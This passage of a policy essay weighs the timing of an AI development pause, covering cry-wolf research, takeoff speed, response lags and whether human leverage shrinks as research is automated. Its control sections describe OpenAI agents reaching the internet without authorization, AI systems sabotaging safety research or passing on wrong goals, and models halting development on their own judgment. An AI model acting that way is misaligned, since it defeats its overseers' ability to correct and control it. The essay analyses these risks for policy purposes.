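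Another of the group's proposals would let companies keep training new models but bar them from using models less than nine months old for AI research. Because training would continue, there would be less potential for a sudden jump than after a pause. The rule would also slow a fast takeoff much more than ordinary progress, so it would do relatively little harm if the alarm were false. Auditors would need to recognize when a model was helping with AI research, which the group thinks they could learn to do.

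Some commenters on the forum post would rather restrict the supply of chips. If a factory opens five years late, its owners cannot quickly make up the lost production, whereas programmers might catch up quickly on delayed software. But restricting chips would be very damaging if the alarm were false, because the shortage would last for years after everyone had agreed there was no takeoff.

An international pause would largely solve the problem of rivals, but it could make the overhang worse. The AI Futures Project thinks a national slowdown could gain at most a year or so, while an international one might gain years or even decades, with unused chips piling up. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were nearly tied, they might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centers were idle. If such a deal collapsed, both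 countries would have a strong incentive to switch those centers back on at once. The AI Futures Project calls the unused chips "dry tinder" and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", a version of nuclear deterrence in which the chips are at stake. Governments would probably need to be very sure of a takeoff before they agreed to such an arrangement.

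## Does a false alarm make the next warning easier to ignore?

A pause that comes too early could also make people less willing to pause again. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, since people may decide the first pause was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance of a real takeoff later on, and a 60% chance that governments would respond to it in time. If a needless pause now lowers the chance of a timely response to 50%, the chance of a real takeoff without one rises from 12% to 15%. That increase would be serious if such a takeoff were likely to end badly. But if a first pause makes governments better at pausing, a timely response could become more likely, which would reduce the risk.

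People use "false alarm" for at least three situations. In a needless pause, governments halt development although no takeoff is under way. In an unheeded call, someone asks for a pause, nobody stops, and nothing terrible happens. In an averted danger, a pause brings a real takeoff under control. To the public, this may look exactly like a needless pause, because the pause also stops the acceleration that would have proved the alarm right. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note on disaster warnings, observes that the public can mistake a near miss for a false alarm, or the reverse.

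### Crying wolf in the laboratory

Much of the early experimental work appears in the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984), which describes experiments where volunteers waited for a shock. His *It's Now or Never* describes a setup in which they received three warnings over three minutes and could protect themselves at any point before the shock was due. Most of those who protected themselves did so right after the first warning. Breznitz found that false alarms had fairly strong and reliable effects, but a volunteer who fears a shock within minutes is in a very different situation from a government considering a pause.

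A later experiment comes closer, because precautions cost money. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, analyzed the choices of 354 students who each played the manager of a road-maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 in play money. Leaving them unsalted cost nothing on a mild night and $5,000 on a freezing one, so salting made sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Most students got advice from a computer, and LeClerc varied how readily it advised salting. The table covers students who got only a temperature forecast and this advice.

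| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salting | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezing nights without a warning | Average expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $1,084 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $1,050 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $1,033 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $1,042 |

The best possible advice, with the threshold at 20%, was to salt on 45 nights, and on 29 of them salting turned out to be unnecessary. When a precaution is a small burden compared with the loss it prevents, a good forecaster will raise many false alarms. So a needless AI pause would not prove that the people who called for it had judged badly.

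Anyone who followed the 20% advice every night would have had an expected cost of $920. Students who got no advice averaged $1,084, and so did those whose computer warned at 10%. In an earlier version of the game, where nearly 60% of the warnings were false, participants followed the advice for an average of three nights before giving up on it.

Warning less often helped only up to a point. Across the whole experiment, decisions improved as the warning threshold rose from 10% to 30%, then got slightly worse at 40%, when most freezing nights came without a warning. Among students who got advice alone, the difference between the 20% and 30% thresholds was too small to distinguish from chance. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes the cry-wolf effect as significant but moderate.

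### Tornadoes and hurricanes

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that, other things being equal, they killed and injured more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The paper also concluded that forecasters could not save lives by warning more or less readily, because the gains and losses would roughly cancel out.

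Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, used 804 telephone interviews to find out whether people had taken protective action, which casualty figures don't show. The interviews took place within weeks of 17 storms or storm warnings. People in counties with higher false alarm rates were less likely to have acted. They estimate that a false alarm rate ten percentage points higher lowered the odds of acting by about 18%.

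But nearly two-thirds of the same people rated false alarms as very rare, at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, though more than half of tornado warnings were false in most of the areas. How often people thought false alarms happened did not predict whether they took shelter. It is hard to see how false alarms could wear down trust without people noticing them, so something else about those counties may explain part of the result. Only 11% of the households in the sample responded, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution.

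Several older studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found no cry-wolf effect. LeClerc cites field data suggesting that most people who evacuate unnecessarily for a hurricane will evacuate again the next time. A cry-wolf effect probably exists, but it is too small and inconsistent to justify assuming that one needless pause would make people ignore the next warning.

AI also differs from the weather in ways that could make the effect stronger or weaker. A county gets many tornado warnings, so one more false alarm changes its record only slightly, while a needless AI pause might be the only one anybody remembers. The pause would also be far more disruptive than an hour spent in the basement. On the other hand, people who hear a warning about AI can try the latest models for themselves, while people who hear a tornado siren often have little other evidence.

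### GPT-2 and the 2023 letter

Two episodes in AI already have a reputation as false alarms. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, but the nine-month delay did very little harm, and it was partly meant to test a more careful way of releasing such models.

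In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but they carried on. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) judge that the letter "seems premature" in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building them. Some people who now support a pause concede that 2023 was too early for one.

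Developers did not heed the letter, so the world never faced the downsides of a pause. The letter asked developers to be confident that a system was safe before building it, and did not predict a disaster within six months. That things have gone well so far does not show that developers had good grounds for confidence. Still, people who remember the letter as a prediction will probably count it as a miss.

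There is little sign that the letter used up public patience. In AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. The companies have not become more dismissive either. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has expressed qualified support for a slowdown, writing that countries should be able to slow frontier development together when needed. Koh and Sanguanmoo, who think the letter came too soon, still favor capping how fast developers can scale up a technology and having regulators adjust the cap as they learn more.

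The letter may still have done damage. Support might have been higher without it, and a poll taken three and a half years later can't separate the letter's effect from everything that has happened since. AI has also become much more capable, which gives people new reasons to worry whatever they thought of earlier warnings. The record is evidence against the stronger claim that an early warning uses up the public's willingness to listen. We can infer much less from it about a needless pause, which would have cost people money.

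### Does one pause make the next one easier?

Supporters of an early pause expect it to make later ones more likely. They think many people who dislike the pace of AI do not demand a pause because they believe nobody can stop the technology, and that seeing governments pause it once would change their minds. They also expect a first pause to force officials to work out, before an emergency, who inspects data centers, which laws apply and whom to call in Beijing.

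The pauses on recombinant DNA research and dangerous virus experiments led to new rules, which let the work continue under supervision. Those rules are useful, but they don't show that biologists or officials became more willing to pause a second time.

A more recent precedent comes from AI itself. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice, although the president's order disclaims any licensing requirement. These events show that the government can act on leading American companies within days. But it restricted who could use finished models,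 and companies could keep training new ones. A ban on research would be harder to enforce, and getting China to join would take far longer.

Opponents would also learn from a first pause. If it turned out to be needless, companies and investors that had lost money would have a grievance to organize around. Critics of public health campaigns could similarly point to the 1976 swine flu vaccinations, which prepared Americans for an epidemic that never came. The government might then be better prepared for the next pause, but the legislature might be more hostile to it.

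A needless pause would probably leave governments more able to pause again, but it could also make them less willing, depending on how much it cost and whether people thought the warning had been reasonable. Officials learn almost nothing about running a pause from a call they ignore, and the people who made the call still risk their credibility. This is a reason to prepare the inspections and legal powers before calling for a pause, although campaigners may answer that governments only prepare once somebody has called for one.

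### Wording a warning that may be wrong

LeClerc also tested whether it helps to tell people how likely the danger is. Half of the groups that got advice also saw the probability of freezing each night. With the threshold at 20%, this lowered the average expected cost from $1,050 to $991, and students followed the advice more closely. Their trust also seemed to rise, though that difference could have been due to chance. Raising the threshold to 30%, which meant fewer false alarms, did not significantly improve expected cost, trust, or how closely students followed the advice.

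*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) supports giving both a probability and a recommendation. In the experiment, eight groups of 30 students played 100 rounds of a game where they could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. Depending on the group, players saw the probability of a loss, a flat recommendation, both or neither. Flat recommendations were better at keeping players on the course they would have chosen without a forecast. Probabilities were better at getting players to change course when they should, because a flat recommendation sounds certain and loses more credibility when it turns out wrong. Players who saw both kept most of the benefits of each.

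A flat "stop now" should lose credibility most when the advice asks people to change course, as a call for a pause does. The 2023 letter gave no probability. A better warning might put the chance of a takeoff at 30%, recommend a pause because the possible loss is so large, and state outright that the alarm will probably prove false. If no takeoff followed, the people who gave the warning would not have to explain away a prediction. In a follow-up study, Bolton and Katok told players how the recommendations were worked out, but found little evidence that this explanation could replace the probability itself.

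These results may overstate how useful probabilities are, because the players in both experiments saw accurate ones. Weather forecasters can check their percentages against thousands of past nights. Nobody has a comparable record for AI takeoffs, so a precise figure could suggest more knowledge than the forecaster has. A range would be more honest, along with the main reasons for doubt and the results that would lead the forecaster to withdraw the warning. *False alarms and near misses* similarly advises officials to be open with the public about the limits of their knowledge, and to explain afterward why a false alarm or near miss happened.

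How a false alarm is explained afterward could matter a great deal. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, while 35% described a warning that nobody had good reason to give, and a few of those spoke of being lied to. After a pause in AI development, the public would need to see the evidence that prompted it to tell which kind of warning it had been. If a government paused development because of evidence as heavily redacted as METR's findings at Anthropic, even people who had supported the pause would have trouble defending it later.

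## What can no longer be undone if the response comes late?

A needless pause wastes money and time, and may reduce trust. Responding late to a real takeoff could do more harm, because some of the damage may be permanent. The amount of damage depends on how fast the takeoff is and how long governments take to react.

### How long would a takeoff last?

The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from the Automated Coder, the milestone at which AI fully automates software engineering, often to the point when AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its pacing proposals use 1.5 years as an example of the time between the two if nobody slows down, but its members' forecasts cover a much wider range. In the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that AI would get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance of under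 three years.

Takeoff speed in that model depends mostly on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The takeoff accelerates if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. Otherwise, it can slow down until companies add more chips. Better coding matters less and less because a company has limited computing power for experiments. Lifland's odds are higher than the model's own (26% and 43%), mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with making chips and the chance that researchers shift to work that needs less computing power. The group later accounted for the time it takes to train each new AI, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

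Forethought thinks the loop in which AI improves AI software could run especially fast. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Forethought's Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. Skeptics doubt that they can. Epoch AI's GATE model gives computing power a larger role, since companies need it both for experiments and for running AI workers. With its median settings, GATE predicts human-level general AI in 2034. This date doesn't tell us how long a takeoff would last, but a shortage of computing power that delays human-level AI would also slow a takeoff.

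Cotra has estimated how much this shortage already matters at Anthropic. She assumes that researchers' labor and computing power for experiments are about equally important, so that

speed of software progress ∝ √(labor × computing power for experiments)

With the same chips, doubling the speed of software progress takes four times the labor. To double Anthropic's overall pace, software would have to improve roughly two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times the labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that doubling the pace has taken about ten times the labor. She still doesn't expect a slow takeoff. If the acceleration compounds, her simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

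These forecasts change quickly. The AI Futures Project now infers from METR's work that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave that less than a 4% chance. Its members now see a 35% to 65% chance of AI that beats experts before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers superintelligence in 2027 a real possibility but worries that some people now treat it as the baseline. He points out that a small change in how fast progress accelerates can move the dates a great deal.

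### Noticing, deciding and enforcing

A government has to notice a takeoff, decide what to do and enforce the decision. The time it has left is

length of takeoff − (noticing + deciding + enforcing)

Some evidence suggests that noticing can take months. On November 5, METR published its judgment that Anthropic's models of July 15, almost four months earlier, had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) took until May to publish a review of Anthropic's February risk report. The review found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk.

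Both cases come from the same company, which cooperated. Auditors already inside a company could be faster, but secrecy could slow detection. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems with the most advanced coding or research skills to themselves.

It is harder to estimate how long deciding and enforcing would take. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June took effect within days, but it covered two finished models. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose a simple pause with little setup time, while an international agreement would take longer because other countries would have to accept the terms and the auditors. The table uses four months for noticing, and its figures for deciding and enforcing are assumptions.

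| Response (months to notice + decide + enforce) | Total lag | 3-month takeoff | 18-month takeoff | 5-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National order (4 + 1 + 1) | 6 months | 3 months too late | 12 months left | 54 months left |
| National law (4 + 6 + 3) | 13 months | 10 months too late | 5 months left | 47 months left |
| International agreement (4 + 12 + 8) | 24 months | 21 months too late | 6 months too late | 36 months left |

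A three-month takeoff would be over before anyone noticed it, so deciding faster would not help. In a five-year takeoff, even a slow treaty would come years before the end. The kind of response matters most in the middle column, where an order would come with a year left but a treaty would come too late.

The table assumes that nobody notices anything before the takeoff starts, which may be too pessimistic, since people are already arguing about the signs. Every month of advance notice would add a month to each cell. But people can argue about the signs without deciding to act on them. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree that AI has reached the Automated Coder milestone, AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones.

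Counting months also hides how much happens in each. Suppose that in an 18-month takeoff, every three-month period brings twice as much progress as the one before. If the first period brings 1 unit, the six periods bring 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 units, 63 in total. After a year, only 15 of those units have happened. If a response planned for that point slips by three months, another 16 units go by, more than in the whole first year. The final three months bring just over half the total. If ideas run out instead, later periods bring less than earlier ones, and much less progress goes by during the same delay.

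### Losing control of AI systems

People lose control of AI systems when they cannot correct or shut down systems that act against their wishes, but the loss need not be permanent. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without authorization. OpenAI later paused training of its most capable models, which shows that people there could still respond.

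Recovery would be much harder if AI systems were designing their own successors. A system with the wrong goals could sabotage safety research or train its successors to share those goals, and the people looking for the flaw would depend on the same systems to explain the research. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes a statement in which OpenAI warned that careless recursive self-improvement could leave people "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand".

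It would also be hard to tell when control had been permanently lost. The AI Futures Project considers several possible markers. An obvious one, such as a billion deaths, might come long after governments had lost the power to intervene. Earlier ones, such as a chief executive who can no longer turn off the company's own data center, would be more useful but are vaguer and harder to agree on. Mowshowitz likewise distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, from a visible takeover. A government that waits for visible harm could therefore act too late to change the outcome.

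People would probably be unable to regain power from AI systems that were far more capable than they were and determined to keep it. The claim that AI would reach that position at all is less well supported. Nobody has shown that a flaw in a model's goals would survive several generations of training, or that people would fail to find it. Experts at a July 2025 CSET workshop disagreed about how likely automated AI research is to lead to extreme outcomes, but the workshop report concluded that such outcomes warrant preparation now.

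### Weights that nobody can recall

Once someone has published or stolen a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the developer cannot recall the copies and may not know how many there are. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company built a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe for training it, and possibly the weights. The recipe could matter more in the long run, because a thief could use it to train further models.

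Model theft is the clearest case of something that can't be undone, because the file is easy to copy and no later pause would delete the copies. The amount of harm is less certain. A stolen model falls behind as better ones appear, and running it at scale takes chips the thief may not have. But if a model can already help someone make a dangerous virus, it will still be able to after better models appear. A pause that began after the theft would also keep the stolen model close to the frontier.

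### A lead that rivals cannot close

GovAI warns that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. In the 18-month example above, suppose a rival follows the same path six months behind. After six months, the leader is 3 units ahead. After 18 months, the leader has 63 units and the rival has 15, so the same six-month lead has grown to 48 units.

The leader might then stop rivals from ever catching up, or use its AI to escape domestic checks on its power. Governments normally depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse an order, and AI systems that replaced them might not refuse. GovAI fears that a decisive lead could severely erode checks and balances within and between countries. Even the prospect of such a lead could provoke a war, and the deaths could not be undone.

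This argument has more steps than the other two, and any of them could fail. The leader would have to stay ahead, prevent theft and turn better software into power over the physical world, which takes factories and equipment. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and Soviet spies helped end it. An AI lead might last longer because the leader could use its AI to stay ahead, but that again assumes the acceleration continues.

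The spread of weights also makes a decisive lead harder to keep, since a rival that steals the leader's best model closes much of the gap. Measures against one can therefore make the other worse. Publishing weights gives more people power and the means to misuse it, but keeping them secret leaves both with a few companies or governments.

### If there is time to correct course

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that society will have time to adapt. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but took time to spread. They recommend resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, over trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which they think concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

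In July, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it.

In September, Narayanan explained why Anthropic's rising automation figures had not changed his mind. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have now reached that point, and they ship software only moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users. He expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify. People would keep the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalize but essential. This would slow progress, which he welcomes because it would give people enough chances to oversee the process.

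METR's November assessment is some evidence against his view, because it found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. But much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which he expects AI to take over, so the assessment can't settle whether the remaining human work will hold progress back.

If it does, a takeoff would look more like the five-year column of the table, and governments could correct many of their mistakes. Resilience is the main defense left once dangerous weights have spread, and it would be useful even if there were no takeoff, because secure software and epidemic response plans also help against ordinary attackers and natural diseases. GovAI also recommends such emergency plans, along with ways to constrain a takeoff.

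It is a much weaker answer to losing control or to a permanent concentration of power, because recovery requires that people can still act. Narayanan accepts part of this point. He calls full recursive self-improvement the stage when the balance between people and AI can break, and thinks it is a better target for regulation than limits on computing power. Such a rule would work only if regulators could tell when a company was approaching that stage, but METR's judgment about Anthropic's July models took almost four months to reach the public.

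## Does the human power to halt AI development shrink as research is automated?

A late response can still work if people can stop AI development once they decide to. Leverage is the practical ability of people and governments to slow, stop or redirect that development, and it requires both means and will. A government that could close every large data center in a week has little leverage if it would never give the order.

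### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, other industries and habits have grown up around it, which makes it hard to change. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). His example was the car. In 1908, a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the problems with air pollution or leaded gasoline.

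Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, so he advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they could find quickly and fix cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies, which included keeping several options open and managing how entrenched a technology becomes. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much flexibility to pay for without some idea of the mistakes ahead. He thinks most technologies fall between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. AI seems to be one of them, since measurements of its progress are poor but still somewhat useful.

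The dilemma has exceptions. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of regulation and finds that people managed some dangerous technologies well despite knowing little about the risks. Nuclear power was manageable because the danger was concentrated in a few facilities with competent operators. Risky biology experiments were too, because funders could withhold money and the researchers knew one another. The article lists AI among the diffuse, loosely defined technologies that are harder to control. That description fits the use of AI better than its development, because a handful of companies build the frontier models in enormous data centers. Frontier development therefore looks more like nuclear power, though automated research could make it more diffuse.

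In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applies the dilemma to his own industry. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 the risks were too vague to write good rules for, so Anthropic supported transparency laws instead. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to justify mandatory testing and a government power to block releases, and he worries that policy is at least a year behind the technology. If he is right, the problem of knowledge has eased, but whether the problem of control has begun depends on several separate changes.

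### Researchers who can refuse

AI companies still need people to build their models. If enough researchers refused to work on a model or resigned, the company would have to slow down. Automation reduces the effect of such refusals and resignations. Under Cotra's assumption that software progress varies with the square root of labor, progress would slow by 29% if people did all the research and half of them left. If AI did 90% of the work and half the people left, total labor would fall by 5% and progress would slow by only 2.5%.

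This calculation assumes that AI could take over from the people who left. If it couldn't, Amdahl's law would apply: when people do the last fifth of the work and everything else waits for them, losing half of them could cut the pace nearly in half. Anthropic notes that each of its engineers and researchers now steers far more work than before. The staff's leverage could therefore last, or even grow, while research is partly automated, and then collapse once AI can do the remaining tasks.

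AI systems might also halt development themselves. Anthropic imagines that future models could be wise enough to do this if they could not make development safe. That would slow a takeoff, but people would not be in control, and it would require good judgment from systems whose judgment was in doubt.

### Review that cannot keep up

Anthropic's shortage of human reviewers is the best evidence that oversight is already under strain. If review hours had stayed the same while each engineer's code output rose eightfold, each line would now get an eighth of the review time. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents.

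That is a real improvement, since people had missed those bugs. But Claude now writes most of the code and also checks it, so people rely more on one AI system's opinion of another's work. Some of the evidence that the work is good also depends on Claude's judgment. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another Claude decides what counts as a success. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

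As long as a person has to approve each change, human review also limits how fast AI research can move. But competition gives companies a reason to drop the requirement, or to keep it in name only. In 2024, a group of international scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that it is still unclear what meaningful approval would involve. Someone who approves a thousand changes without reading them might technically satisfy the rule. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* treats the volume of work as a central concern and tries to estimate how much research output people would have to supervise.

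Someone who doesn't understand the research can still cut the power to a data center, but they can't tell when to do it or correct a project instead of ending it. So a government whose experts had fallen behind might have to choose between a complete halt and doing nothing.

### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose leverage without a takeoff or any plot by AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Pay for work makes up about 60% of the American economy, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. If AI did most of this work, governments would have less reason to listen to their citizens. Some oil-rich states already listen less to their citizens because they can fund themselves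 without taxing them.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies and countries to hand control to AI, since any that kept people in charge would fall behind. The companies that gained most could then use their wealth to shape public opinion and the laws that might restrain them.

A halt would become harder in at least two ways. First, politicians might come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, and checking that advice might take more AI. Second, governments might automate their armies and police. Amodei warns that drones could obey unlawful orders that trained people would be more likely to reject. A government with an obedient automated army could still shut down an AI company, but it would have less to fear from citizens who demanded a shutdown.

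The whole argument rests on incentives and history, and nobody has measured how far this has gone. The evidence on advice is mostly anecdotal. One commenter on Katja Grace's *AI pause the case for ASAP* reports that colleagues already use Claude to persuade their managers, who use it to persuade customers, but that is much less dependence than a parliament that can't think without AI.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show people heading for disaster without resisting. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was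 often short-lived, and he expects a rival bloc to form among people whose jobs and investments depend on AI. His objection makes a political struggle seem likely, but it gives little reason to think the side that wants to stop AI would win.

Dependence on AI is also a smaller obstacle to a pause than to a shutdown, because hospitals and businesses could keep using existing models. A pause is harder for an army that fears a rival's next model, because the army depends on future progress as well as existing systems.

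### Computing sites that are harder to find

Governments can locate frontier AI development today because it takes so many chips, but better algorithms reduce the number needed for a given capability. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips, and that inspectors can reliably find any site with more than 1,000. If better algorithms halve the number of chips needed every year, the training will fall below the inspectors' threshold in six to seven years. If automated research halves the number every three months, that will happen in about 20 months.

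Limiting the supply of chips would also not be enough to stop a takeoff if better software alone could sustain it, which Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes as plausible. A hidden site would still trail the largest data centers, which could use the same algorithms on far more chips, but the AI it developed could still be dangerous.

The number of chips in the world is growing too. *Stop AI Now* lists this among the reasons that stopping gets harder every day, along with companies getting richer and AI becoming more embedded in society and infrastructure. The essay also warns that eventually no person or institution may be in a position to stop AI development. These trends are real, but the essay doesn't show that together they outweigh the trends in the other direction.

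### What could make a halt easier

Political will to intervene in AI development has probably grown since 2023. Amodei recalls that it used to be hard to convince policymakers that AI needed more than a hands-off approach. He thinks Mythos Preview changed this, because its hacking ability showed that AI models matter to national security. Public concern is also high, and job losses could raise it further.

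The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June made one commenter on Grace's post more confident in the government's ability to restrain AI development. Another guessed that the government could get about 80% of the way to a proper pause by telling the big American companies to stop and working out the details later. A more pessimistic reader expected failed rounds of negotiation, followed by an agreement that would take effect two years later. The last two could both be right, since the 80% guess was about an American order and the pessimistic prediction was about an international agreement.

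Leverage over foreign developers is very low, but it could rise if inspectors found reliable ways to check that training had stopped. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify each other's promises, but says such arrangements took decades to build.

Larger data centers could make inspection easier, because there are fewer places to watch and each is harder to hide. If frontier AI development keeps needing more chips, this could offset some of the effect of better algorithms. But the companies buying those chips are growing richer and can spend more on lobbying against a halt. Scientific American, however, treats the scale of the infrastructure as a complication for monitoring.

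AI could also help people keep control of AI. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April, Claude agents worked on the safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured progress as the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. But the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Similar agents might help auditors read code that people no longer have time to read, although the auditors would then have to trust the agents.

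### When would leverage peak?

If will grows while the means shrink, leverage may rise before it falls. A simple way to see this is to write

chance of a successful halt = chance that governments order one × chance that the order works

The table applies this to five stages of automation. All the probabilities are invented.

| Stage | Governments order a halt | The order works | Successful halt |
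|---|---|---|---|
| People do nearly all AI research | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| AI does about a quarter | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| AI does most of it | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| AI does nearly all of it | 70% | 30% | 21% |
| AI does all of it, and most other jobs | 80% | 10% | 8% |

The chance of a successful halt rises as long as the will to order one grows by a larger factor than the means to carry it out shrink. Between the second and third stages, the chance of an order grows by two-thirds and the chance that it works falls by a quarter, so the overall chance rises. Between the third and fourth stages, the chance of an order grows by only two-fifths and the chance that it works halves, so the overall chance falls.

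Nobody has measured where the real peak is. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August suggests that its situation, at least, resembles the second row. People there still choose the research directions, and frontier training still takes large, visible data centers. Leverage over American companies therefore seems higher than it was in 2023, and it may still be rising. It seems likely to peak before AI does nearly all the research, because at about that point refusals stop having much effect, human review becomes a formality, and algorithms may improve much faster.

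Governments' leverage to halt AI development could peak soon. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will surpass the best human research teams in 2027, that leverage may start to fall in a year or so. If progress stalls, it could keep rising for years as evidence accumulates and inspection improves. International leverage might peak later than American leverage, because most of the tools it depends on do not exist yet.

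### Is it harder to pause at human level?

In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Michael Dickens (2026) argues, for four reasons, that a pause would be harder to achieve if it were left until AI reaches human level, meaning it can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. He is replying to people who favor a pause but want to wait until then, because they think AI won't be catastrophically dangerous before that point and that human-level AI would help with safety research.

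The first is money. Human-level AI would be so valuable that companies would probably lobby fiercely to keep developing it. But during a pause they could still use the model they already had. A company earning a large income from selling human-level labor might find a pause easier to bear than would a company today that is counting on its next model to repay its debts. It would still be strongly tempted to continue if investors expected the next model to be worth far more.

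Dickens also argues that AI good enough to speed up safety work would speed up capabilities work even more, because capabilities are easier to measure. If one person in a garage could do research that once took a team of experts, secret projects would be much harder to catch. Anthropic's results offer some support for the point about measurement. On the easily scored task of speeding up the code that trains a small AI model, its models' average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. The safety problem that its agents did so well on also had a clear numerical score. But someone working in a garage would have few chips, so the danger from secret projects depends on how far better algorithms can replace computing power.

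His third reason concerns companies that plan to stay ahead and then use their lead to work on safety at the last moment. They would then have to choose between a certain loss of profit and an uncertain risk of disaster, and Dickens expects them to talk themselves into continuing. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a similar argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters. When nobody knows how many fish a fishery can safely yield, political pressure favors the optimistic estimates, and people take too many. The comparison makes Dickens's prediction more believable, though his point is mainly about companies that stop alone. A government that ordered everyone to stop would not have the same profits at stake.

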